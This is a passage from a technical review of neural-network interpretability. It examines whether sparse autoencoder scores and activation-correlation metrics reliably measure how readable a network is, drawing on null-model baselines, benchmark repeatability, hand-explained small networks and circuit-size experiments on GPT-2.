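- **Fully randomised.** Random weights replace all the trained ones, with the same mean and variance in each weight matrix.
- **Randomised except for the embeddings.** The model keeps its learned vectors for individual tokens.
- **Step 0.** The model as it was before any training.
- **Noise control.** The trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word looks different each time.

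For each SAE, a language model wrote a description of what seemed to activate each of 100 sampled directions. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the direction, a test called fuzzing. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the explanation scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. On measures of how well the SAE reconstructed activations, the trained and randomised networks were also closer to each other than to the control. The gap in explanation scores was wider in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues estimated uncertainty from five seeds only for the 70-million-parameter model, so they could not have ruled out a small difference in the largest one.

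The likely reason is that a random network still responds consistently to the same word. One SAE direction from the twelfth layer of an untrained model responded to the word "trainers". That response is easy to describe and predict, so an explanation of it can be correct even though the network has learned nothing.

Another measure did separate the trained networks from the randomised ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of the tokens that activated each direction, which is low when the direction responds to only one or two tokens. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, and some directions responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Directions in randomised models were generally more tied to individual tokens. SAEs on trained models can therefore find learned structure that an average explanation score misses. The study covers one family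 of models and one dataset, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from randomised ones.

Other methods can distinguish trained networks from randomised ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw dimensions of three language models, without SAEs. Its detection score was 0.801 for trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 for a randomised version, and the gap was about as large in the other two models. It used only one random seed, so the variation between randomised networks is unknown. Because methods differ in whether they pass this test, a null comparison has to use the same metric and pipeline as the claim it checks.

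A second kind of null model randomises part of the SAE and leaves the language model unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests three baselines of this kind. The first freezes the SAE's output directions at random values, the second keeps those directions close to random starting values, and the third freezes the part that determines when each direction fires. In each case, the rest of the SAE trains normally.

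| Score | SAE with random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Automated explanation | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One baseline was not purely random, because it could move each direction up to 37 degrees from its random start. Even so, these scores are weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the network's own features. In an artificial dataset with 3,200 known features of unequal frequency, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. A researcher using an effective feature count could run the same check by testing whether the difference between two networks remains when the SAE's directions are random.

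### Whether SAE scores are repeatable

Even a valid score must be repeatable before a small difference in it can be trusted. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. Running each test five times on the same SAE, with different random choices in the evaluation, showed the smallest difference that two single runs could reliably detect. For automated explanations, this was 0.016, on an average score of 0.839. For one setting of targeted probe perturbation, which removes SAE directions to check whether this affects only the intended concept, it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

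These thresholds cover only noise in the evaluation. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between variants that clearly exceeded seed and checkpoint noise, and four of those were basic reconstruction measures. On several other scores, the best variant differed with each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have reported a winner chosen largely by chance.

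Some tests had worse problems than noise. On artificial data with known features, one test of how well SAEs remove spurious correlations ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Training simple classifiers to detect concepts from a few SAE directions was a better test, because their accuracy generally rose with the quality of the recovered features. But many SAEs scored almost perfectly on the easiest version, so it could barely distinguish the good ones.

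Automated explanation scores also depend on choices outside the SAE. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the sample of activating examples, the model that writes explanations and the wording of those explanations. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in every score tested than the SAE's architecture did. Changing only the text collection moved one average score in Pythia-160M between 0.567 and 0.705.

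They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that comes from stable differences between features. Its value never exceeded 0.35 for fuzzing, the main score in the study of randomised transformers. This doesn't overturn that study's result, because a low value means the score ranks individual features poorly, and an average over 100 features can be much steadier. Heap and colleagues found similar results with detection, a related test of identifying which passages activate a feature.

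An SAE can learn different features when only its random seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 directions on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with the standard sparsity penalty.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so the higher figure does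 not show that SAEs became more reliable after 2025.

The unstable features fired less often, and removing many of them changed GPT-2's predictions only modestly, whereas removing far fewer stable ones did more damage. As a group, the unstable features covered similar regions of activation space across SAEs. The SAEs seem to have divided the same region along different axes, much as the rotated units in earlier examples carried the same two features.

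The SAE's random seed affects some metrics more than others. An unstable feature may have no counterpart in another SAE, so its overlap score can't be compared, while a total count could stay similar even if many individual features change. A researcher can train several SAEs on each network to see how much a metric varies, then average the scores. The average still counts as one observation, because training ten SAEs on one network doesn't measure how much the score would change if the network itself were retrained.

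## Checking the metrics on networks whose workings are known

A researcher can calibrate a readability metric by computing it on networks whose readability is already established and checking whether it ranks them correctly. The earlier tests on compiled programs and toy models checked whether ψ measures superposition, not whether it ranks networks by readability.

Accuracy can't supply the established ranking, so it has to come from someone who built the network or worked out its mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Each had learned to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits was odd or even, and all 30 were 100% accurate. At a threshold of 0.9, the smallest sufficient set of hidden units had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four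 in one.

Three groups of small networks come close to meeting this requirement. The correlations and effective unit counts given for them below are calculated or inferred from the published descriptions, not measured.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 at a time and picked favourites, and the site mutated and recombined the small networks that generated them. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. It has no other inputs, so a picture of a hidden unit's activation at every pixel is a complete record of what that unit does.

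Kumar and colleagues, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took the evolved networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple and rewrote each as a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. For each image, they also trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the image using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method. The outputs of the two networks look identical.

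In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate hidden units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network has only 24 distinct unit pictures because many units copy a value forward to a later layer. In the SGD network, most unit pictures are irregular patchworks with fine-grained patterns, and left-right symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers.

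Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and observed how the image changed. In the evolved networks, one weight opens the skull's mouth, another makes the skull wink, and another swings the apple's stem. In the SGD networks, similar changes distort the whole image or alter several features at once. For example, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem.

The SGD pattern is the fractured entangled representation that they hypothesize conventional training tends to produce. "Fractured" means that a network handles one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for each side of the skull. "Entangled" means that aspects that should vary independently affect one another.

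This kind of entanglement is about what happens when somebody changes the network, so it is closer to the steering side effects that Mueller and colleagues measured than to correlation. Fracture could lower the correlation. Suppose one unit draws the left eye and another draws the right, each active on a separate 10% of the pixels. Their correlation is only −0.11, although both perform the same function of drawing an eye. Kumar and colleagues describe the skull's two pathways as "uncorrelated yet entangled".

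The paper covers three images and relies on visual judgement, with no numerical score for regularity, correlation or effective units. It displays weight changes selected to show both kinds of network "in their best light", but the full set is also published. The evolved networks differ from the SGD networks in training method and also have far fewer connections. SGD failed to learn the skull when restricted to those connections, so the effects of the two differences are hard to separate.

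Kumar and colleagues tested whether the SGD network is just as orderly along different axes, like the rotated pairs of units in earlier examples. Redrawing its activations along their principal components made them look slightly tidier, but still far from the evolved network's. They then changed weights along random directions, which is equivalent to changing a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull still varied in recognisable ways and the SGD skull still fell apart. SGD networks that used only ReLU units also looked disorganised, so the evolved networks' unusual mixture of sine, Gaussian and other functions does not cause the disorder.

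Correlation may well reverse the visual ranking. Smooth, symmetric pictures contain fewer independent patches than irregular ones, so unrelated pictures of this kind correlate more strongly by chance. The expected absolute correlation is about 0.06 for irregular pictures with 200 independent patches and about 0.11 for regular ones with 50. A layer of 20 such units would have a participation ratio of 18.3 with the irregular pictures and 14.4 with the regular ones. The more orderly network would therefore look worse on correlation, and it would look better on the unit count only to a researcher who treats fewer directions as a good sign.

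Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have fractured representations too. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three of three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-3 uses separate mechanisms for the same operation. GPT-4 did not make the mistake. The skull networks produce identical outputs through different mechanisms, so neither the error nor its disappearance is strong evidence about the language models' internal mechanisms.

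### What the follow-ups measured

Two papers from November 2026 tested parts of the hypothesis. *Are UFOs Real?* tests whether gradient descent can produce orderly hidden units if training rewards them. It adds a second network, an autoencoder, that compresses the first network's activations and then rebuilds them. Training penalizes the first network for whatever the autoencoder can't rebuild. In one version, the autoencoder must compress each unit's entire picture into two numbers.

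Networks trained this way to draw the butterfly had visibly more regular and symmetric units. This weakens the suggestion that orderly representations require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. However, the units were again judged by eye, and the results varied with the random seed. The paper describes the network from the two-number version as having many redundant, regular units. Such units probably correlate strongly, so this network too would likely score worse on correlation than its disorderly counterpart.

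The paper's numerical evidence is the speed of grokking. A small transformer learning division modulo 97 normally took a median of 98,000 steps to generalise, and the fastest version of the method, which regularised attention weights, cut this to 8,000. Applying the penalty to hidden units, which is closer to the butterfly experiment, made generalisation only two to three times faster. One of these versions cut the median to 31,000 steps, but an autoencoder with frozen random weights achieved 41,000 in the same setting. Much of that gain may therefore come from forcing activations through a narrow bottleneck, whether or not the autoencoder has learned what regular activations look like.

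Faster generalisation also isn't the same as readability. *Are UFOs Real?* reports neither an average correlation nor an effective unit count, and says that the field needs better measures of fracture. It also warns against judging a representation bad because people find it hard to interpret.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the behavioural prediction that if a network encodes a regularity once, retraining it on part of its input should change the rest coherently and do less damage. They measured damage as the error on the part left out of retraining, and did not use activation correlation or effective unit counts for the comparison.

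Their simplest example is a network built by hand to compute the absolute value of *x* as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They compared it with SGD networks of the same size, four layers of 20 units. They retrained each network on positive inputs only, lowering the target's slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again, 20 times. The hand-built network kept its accuracy on negative inputs much better if the slope changed in small steps. When the new target was a sawtooth wave, which breaks the symmetry, the hand-built network forgot more than the SGD networks.

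This hand-built network is useful for calibrating the metrics because nobody has to judge how orderly it looks. The two active units in its first layer are the opposed ReLU pair from an earlier example, and their activations have a correlation of −0.6 if *x* is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

The Picbreeder networks also forgot less than SGD networks when Lehman and Stanley retrained both on a small rectangle of the image. This held even against the best SGD design found in a search over depth, width, optimiser and activation function. The new targets mostly came from changing single weights in the Picbreeder networks, which could have favoured those networks. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model produce two further targets for the skull, a smaller nose and a differently opened mouth, and the advantage remained. The advantage disappeared when the target was an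 arbitrary X painted on one side of the face.

Adding spare units to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more, even though the enlarged networks initially drew the same images. The results support a real difference in organisation beyond what the pictures suggest. But they measure how well a network adapts to compatible changes, and a network could adapt well while being hard to explain.

### A dense circuit with a short explanation

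The next network looks too mixed to interpret but has a simple mechanism. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained it on the Universal-AND problem. The network receives 100 on/off inputs, exactly three of which are on at a time, and has to report for each of the 4,950 pairs whether both inputs are on. Its one hidden layer has 1,000 ReLU neurons, too few to give each pair its own.

Training produced a dense solution, in which every neuron contributes to every output, whereas theorists had proposed solutions in which most weights are zero. Each neuron's incoming weights take roughly two values, about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no discernible pattern in which inputs get which value.

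The explanation starts by choosing any pair of inputs and sorting the neurons by their weights for that pair. Class A has the positive weight for both inputs, class C has the negative weight for both, and classes B1 and B2 have one of each. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, the neurons output:

| First input | Second input | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
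| Off | Off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Off | On | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | On | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the correct output. The output weights can produce it by adding classes A and C and subtracting the other two, and the trained output weights that Newgas plotted closely matched this combination. For a different pair of inputs, the same neurons fall into different classes, so the network can reuse all of them for every pair.

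Other active inputs add interference. By Newgas's approximation, the interference in a single neuron has a standard deviation of about 0.26, slightly more than the largest value in the table. No single neuron is therefore reliable, but each class contains between about 60 and 560 neurons, and averaging over them removes most of the interference. The variance of the remaining error is roughly proportional to s²/d, where *s* is the number of active inputs and *d* is the number of neurons.

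The network kept this dense design even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair. Other solutions began to replace it when ten or more inputs were on at once, especially if the network had few neurons. Some of these solutions just added the two inputs together instead of computing AND.

The idealised weights are simple enough that the metrics can be estimated by hand. With three inputs on, a neuron outputs 0.35 if all three have the positive weight and zero otherwise, so it is active about 42% of the time. If the neurons' weights are independent of one another, the average absolute correlation is about 0.06 and the participation ratio of the correlation matrix is about 160. Counting units by activation mass instead gives nearly 1,000.

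A clean network with one neuron per pair would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.001 and about 4,850 effective directions. Correlation correctly ranks this network as easier to read, but the sixtyfold gap greatly exaggerates the difference. Much of the gap arises because each clean neuron is active on only 0.06% of inputs. ψ is harder to predict because it depends on what the SAE finds. For the dense network, it would be 0.1 if the SAE found the 100 inputs and about 5 if it found all the pairs.

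The dense network is readable because a short rule describes how its weights are distributed, so nobody has to explain 1,000 neurons separately. Someone who studied single neurons would see only that each responds to about 75 unrelated inputs. The explanation is also easier to find because every input and output in the task already has a label.

### AlgZoo and the limits of understanding

Networks with far fewer weights can be much harder to explain. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest.

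| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not understood, despite substantial effort |

To count as understanding a network, ARC requires an explanation that estimates the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. ARC then adds up the explanation's surprise in bits, counting every check that could have come out differently and anything about the accuracy that remains unexplained. The explanation is complete if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

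For the 10-parameter network, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the output is a simple linear function. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, and comparing coefficients in four regions took another 4. In each of the two remaining regions, a pair of coefficients had to match to within one part in 2,048, which took 22 bits in total. This adds up to 40 bits, which is plausibly how much information training had to supply. ARC could also write a version of the network by hand that is always right.

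The number of regions grows too quickly for this method to work on the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for features instead. It found one unit that approximately tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and another that approximately tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. Three more units each compute a maximum and subtract the latest number. One takes the maximum of the whole list, and the other two each leave out one particular number. If leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest.

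These five units have mostly sparse connections. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, and ARC has no comparable account of them. ARC built a 22-unit network by hand that uses the leave-one-out idea and is 99% accurate, but could not match most of the trained network's units to it. ARC says that even estimating the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does would be a major breakthrough. *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk from August 2026 (Hilton, 2026), still presented the collection as uninterpreted.

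A reader can therefore explain part of the 432-parameter network, including some very strongly correlated units. If ARC's descriptions are exact and the ten numbers are independent and Gaussian, the three units that subtract the latest number have pairwise correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 at the end of the list. They usually give the same output because the number left out is rarely the largest. When their outputs differ, the difference reveals the largest number's position. A researcher using correlation to find the most confusing units would pick three that ARC has already explained.

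Effective unit counts have the same weakness. Ten leave-one-out units with pairwise correlations of 0.96 would have a participation ratio of 1.1, although the network would need the small differences among all ten to find the position.

The comparison between the 32- and 432-parameter networks is of limited use for calibration. The smaller network can have at most four effective directions and the larger one at most 16, so a low count would probably pick out the more readable network, but so would the number of parameters, without measuring activations. The networks also differ in list length and accuracy. Dense connections don't explain the difference in understanding either, since Newgas's network is fully dense. The relevant difference is that Newgas found a short rule behind the weights and ARC has not.

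### Comparing the expected values with what is known

In the next table, the first column describes the networks and the second gives what researchers have established about them. The other two columns are inferred.

| Networks | Known about readability | Expected average absolute correlation | Expected effective directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved and SGD networks for the same image | The evolved one looks more orderly, and single weights have recognisable effects | Probably higher in the evolved network | Probably fewer in the evolved network |
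| Hand-built absolute-value network | Fully known by construction | 0.6 in the first layer | 1.5 out of 2 |
| Dense Universal-AND network | Explained by a short rule | About 0.06 | About 160 out of 1,000 |
| AlgZoo networks with 32 and 432 parameters | The smaller one is more or less understood, the larger one is not | Can't be predicted, but very high among some explained units | At most 4 and at most 16 |

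Neither metric has a range of values that identifies readable networks. People can explain both the absolute-value network and the Universal-AND network, but average correlation is high in the first and low in the second. The effective count is a large share of the width in one network and a small share in the other.

Measuring the networks directly would be better than relying on these inferences, and it would take little work. Kumar and colleagues have published their networks, and ARC's collection includes five more networks with the 432-parameter design, trained from different seeds. The Picbreeder networks should be measured one layer at a time, because their layered versions copy values forward. A value carried through five layers would add ten perfect correlations to an average taken across all layers.

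Ranking a few pairs correctly would be weak evidence that a metric measures readability. A metric unrelated to readability has a one-in-eight chance of ranking three independent pairs correctly. The three Picbreeder images are also not fully independent tests, because the same system produced all the evolved networks and the same training method produced all their counterparts. A convincing calibration would need many networks of equal size and accuracy, with readability scored by people who had not seen the metric values.

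## Comparing the metrics with the size of the circuit behind a behaviour

Researchers know how only a few networks work, and most of those are tiny. For an ordinary language model, they can instead recover the circuit behind one behaviour and count its connections. A smaller circuit leaves less to explain. If better scores on activation correlation and effective unit count mean that a network is easier to read, networks with better scores should usually have smaller circuits.

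### Recovering and scoring a circuit

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The score *Y* is the model's raw output for "Mary" minus its raw output for "John".

In GPT-2 Small, the components are 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. The 32,491 connections mentioned earlier are its edges, each of which carries one component's output to a later one. To recover the circuit, a researcher takes these steps:

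1. Pair each clean prompt with a corrupted prompt that swaps the names, so that the right answer becomes "John".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record what every edge carries.
3. Estimate how much *Y* would change if one edge carried its corrupted value and the rest of the model ran on the clean prompt. Do this for every edge.
4. Keep the *k* edges with the largest estimated effects, positive or negative, and fix all the others at their corrupted values.
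5. Calculate faithfulness as before, but with the corrupted run as the baseline instead of average activations:

F(k) = [Y(circuit) − Y(corrupted)] / [Y(clean) − Y(corrupted)]

The circuit's size is the smallest *k* tested at which F(k) reaches a target, usually 85%, a convention that *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) credits to Hanna and colleagues. If swapping the names exactly reverses the model's preference, so that Y(corrupted) equals −Y(clean), a circuit with 50% faithfulness favours neither name. A circuit with 85% faithfulness keeps 70% of the full model's preference for the right name, and one with 95% keeps 90%.

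Testing every edge in step 3 would take tens of thousands of runs per prompt. Edge attribution patching instead estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the slope of *Y* with respect to that activation. This scores all the edges in two forward passes and one backward pass. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, the method underestimates an edge's effect if the slope is near zero at the clean prompt. For example, suppose *Y* = min(*a*, 1), where the activation *a* is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge lowers *Y* by 1, but the estimated effect is zero because the slope at *a* = 3 is zero.

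A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. If *a* is 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 at five such points, the average slope is 0.4 and the estimate is 1.2, which is much closer to the true effect.

### A matched test on GPT-2 Small

Elimadi used this method to test whether models with cleaner internal statistics have smaller circuits. He trained seven copies of the released GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy was trained normally. The other six were also trained on token embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) altered to raise the loss. These six differed in how large the alterations could be and how much weight the altered embeddings had in training.

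All seven copies scored between 99.4% and 99.6% on IOI, so differences between their circuits can't be due to one of them having lost the skill. For the main comparison, Elimadi chose the adversarially trained model that best withstood the attack. The attack raised its loss by 0.36 nats, compared with 1.64 for the standard model.

The robust model's activations had 2.65% lower SAE reconstruction error than the standard model's, and the two models' ranges across three SAE seeds did not overlap. On activations rescaled to equal length, the reduction was about 12%, so the size of the gap depends on the scale used. At the positions that matter for IOI, the robust model had 26% fewer active SAE features than the standard one (1,196 versus 1,612). Adversarial training had raised feature counts in some of the image classifiers discussed earlier, so the same reduction may not occur in other networks.

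The number of edges each model needed depended on the target:

| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The small difference in SAE error between the two models stayed the same, but their circuits were the same size at 85%, differed fourfold at 90% and differed eightfold at 95%. At 70%, the model with the cleaner statistics needed more edges. A researcher who tested only one level could therefore have concluded that the statistics don't predict circuit size (at the conventional 85%) or that they strongly predict it (at 95%).

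Even the smaller circuits are hard to read, since a thousand edges between whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks is far more than anyone has explained by hand. The standard model's 95% circuit contains about half of the model's edges.

### How solid the eightfold gap is

The faithfulness values behind the table show why the target matters so much:

| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
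|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust model | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With 1,000 edges, the two models differ by only four percentage points. The standard model gains four more points from the next 7,000 edges, so raising the target from 86% to 92% makes its circuit 16 times larger. The last part of its behaviour may be spread over thousands of weak connections. The ranking may also contribute to the plateau, because it selects edges by the size of their effect and so includes some that work against the right answer.

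The grid is also coarse, so a reported size of 16,000 means that the curve crossed the target somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000 edges. The true ratio could be from 4 to 16 at the 95% target, and from 2 to almost 8 at 90%. At 85%, where the reported sizes are tied, the true sizes could differ by nearly a factor of two in either direction, although interpolating between the grid points gives about 910 edges for the standard model and 870 for the robust one.

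The robust model's faithfulness also falls from 0.97 to 0.92 when its circuit grows from 2,000 to 4,000 edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) handles such dips by scoring each circuit size by the worst result at that size or any larger one. Under this rule, the robust model needs 8,000 edges to reach 95%, and the standard model still needs 16,000. The gap at 95% shrinks from eightfold to twofold, while the gap at 90% stays fourfold.

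The direction of the difference at high targets is better supported than its size. All six adversarially trained models needed fewer edges than the standard model at 90% and 95%. In a second pair, trained on a different text collection, the standard model needed 4,000 edges at 90% and 8,000 at 95%, while the adversarially trained model needed 1,000 and 2,000. The two standard models differed by a factor of two at 95%, which suggests how much the result can vary for reasons other than adversarial training.

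Elimadi also tested Greater-Than, in which the model completes a date range with a later year. Both models first reached 85% with 128 edges and 90% with 256, so the gap at 90% did not appear on this task. At 95% the standard model needed 8,000 edges and the robust one 2,000. But adversarial training had also lowered the task score from 0.67 to 0.44, so the smaller circuit may simply reflect a weaker behaviour.

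### Effective directions beside edge counts

Elimadi also measured two summaries of the covariance eigenvalues, the participation ratio and the decay exponent (called *b* earlier). The next table lists them beside the edge counts for all seven models. The first column gives the maximum alteration, as a share of the average embedding length, and its weight in the training loss.

| Alteration, weight | Participation ratio | Decay exponent | Active features | Edges for 85% | Edges for 90% | Edges for 95% |
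|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 3.815 | 0.923 | 1,601 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 5%, 0.2 | 3.689 | 0.947 | 1,483 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5%, 0.2 | 3.695 | 0.955 | 1,408 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10%, 0.2 | 3.681 | 0.961 | 1,371 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5%, 0.5 | 3.782 | 0.964 | 1,370 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5%, 0.5 | 3.732 | 0.976 | 1,266 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
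| 10%, 0.5 (robust) | 3.716 | 0.987 | 1,182 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The feature counts here are averages over three SAEs, so they differ slightly from those given above.

The robust model's participation ratio is 2.6% lower than the standard model's, and its decay exponent is 6.9% higher. Both differences mean that the robust model's variance is concentrated in fewer directions, and its circuit is also smaller at 90% and 95%. Among the six adversarially trained models, however, higher participation ratios go with smaller circuits. The three models with the lowest ratios need 2,000 edges at 90%, and the three with higher ratios need 1,000.

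The decay exponent and the feature count put the six models in the right order at 90%, but the evidence is weak. Only one feature separates the two groups (1,370 against 1,371), and their circuit sizes differ by one step of the grid. The weight given to altered inputs separates the groups just as well, so it may have caused the changes in both the statistics and circuit size. At 95% all six models tie. At 85% the one model that stands out needs more edges than the standard model, although it has fewer active features.

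The participation ratio and the exponent can disagree because they describe different parts of the spectrum. A participation ratio below 4 in a space of 768 dimensions depends mostly on a few directions with very large variance, while Elimadi fitted the exponent without the five largest eigenvalues. Elimadi trained only one standard model on each text collection, so a 2.6% difference in the participation ratio may be no larger than retraining would produce.

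### What circuit size owes to the method

The edge count is an estimate, and it can change while the network stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recovered the Greater-Than circuit of a Llama model with about a billion parameters under seven settings of edge attribution. Six of the settings produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, but these circuits ranged in size from 10 to 28 edges.

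They also resampled the prompts and found that two circuits for the same task shared on average 56% of the edges that appeared in either. They suggest calling a circuit stable only if this overlap exceeds 80% across at least 100 resamples. Elimadi recovered each circuit once, from 200 prompts. His edge counts may vary less than the choice of edges, but he didn't measure how much the counts vary.

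The measure of success affects circuit size even more. Depending on the measure, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 can have three edges or many thousands. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a circuit only has to rank the right name above the wrong one to pass an IOI prompt. The researchers set all edges outside the circuit to zero and used optimisation to search for edges that work together, instead of ranking edges one by one. In GPT-2 they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that were both 100% accurate but shared only 96 edges. They also found a circuit of three edges that was 86.7% accurate.

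Elimadi used the same method on both models, which removes much of this problem but perhaps not all of it. EAP-IG estimates slopes along a path between two sets of token embeddings, and adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to changes in those embeddings. The estimates could therefore be more accurate for the robust model. Ranking its edges more accurately would give it a smaller circuit even if the two mechanisms were equally complex. Directly patching a sample of edges in both models would test whether the estimates differ in accuracy.

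Self-repair can also distort the ranking. When a researcher disables one component, others may compensate, so an important edge looks dispensable. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of their three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Elimadi tried to account for self-repair by adding backup components to each circuit. That test covered only 10 to 14 whole components and stayed far below 85% faithfulness, so it doesn't settle whether self-repair affects the gaps at 90% and 95%.

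Part of the circuit found for a task may have little to do with that particular task. Li and Subramani (2026) recovered circuits for six tasks in five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. For circuits found with EAP-IG, the average difference in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points.

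Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks than circuits made of whole components, but they changed from one example to the next. Typically, 3.9% of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits, compared with 88.6% for whole components. A component count may therefore include many general-purpose components, and a neuron count may reflect the particular prompt more than the task.

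A single task can also involve several circuits. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small used almost entirely different edges for two groups of subject-verb agreement templates. IOI circuits also differed between templates. Elimadi's prompts use two name orders, so his circuits may combine two mechanisms, and the robust model could have needed fewer edges because its two mechanisms overlap more. Recovering a separate circuit for each order would test this.

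### Active components that the task does not need

A unit can be active without affecting the output, as in the two-unit networks earlier. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested how often activity that looks relevant to a task affects accuracy on it. For each of four tasks in three language models, Xu selected attention heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. For comparison, Xu did the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

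For IOI, the obvious candidates are "name-mover" heads, which attend from the end of the sentence to the name that the model should output. All three models prefer the right name on at least 99.6% of prompts, but removing their five strongest name-movers had very different effects:

| Model | Change in accuracy without name-movers (percentage points) | Average change without random heads |
|---|---|---|
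| OLMoE 1B-7B | −18 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 1B | −17 | −9.6 |
| Pythia 1B | +7 | +2.7 |

Pythia does not depend on the heads that attend to the right name. The heads that mattered most attend to the previous token, and removing them lowered accuracy by 82 points. Removing the corresponding heads from OLMoE raised accuracy by 26 points.

Some heads that look relevant even lower accuracy. In one task, the prompt states where two people live, and the model has to name one person's city. Removing five heads that attended to the right city raised Pythia's accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of any text and attended less to the city.

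Xu studied one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences between models could be due to variation between training runs. Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, whereas Elimadi measured 99.7% for the released model. This difference probably comes from the prompts or the set-up, and it does not affect the results for the three larger models.

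An effective count did not identify the heads that matter for a task either. Xu tracked the entropy count of each head's output through training, calling it the "participation ratio". Most of the top-ranked heads were general-purpose heads in the first two layers. To find the heads behind a particular task, Xu still had to examine attention patterns and then intervene.

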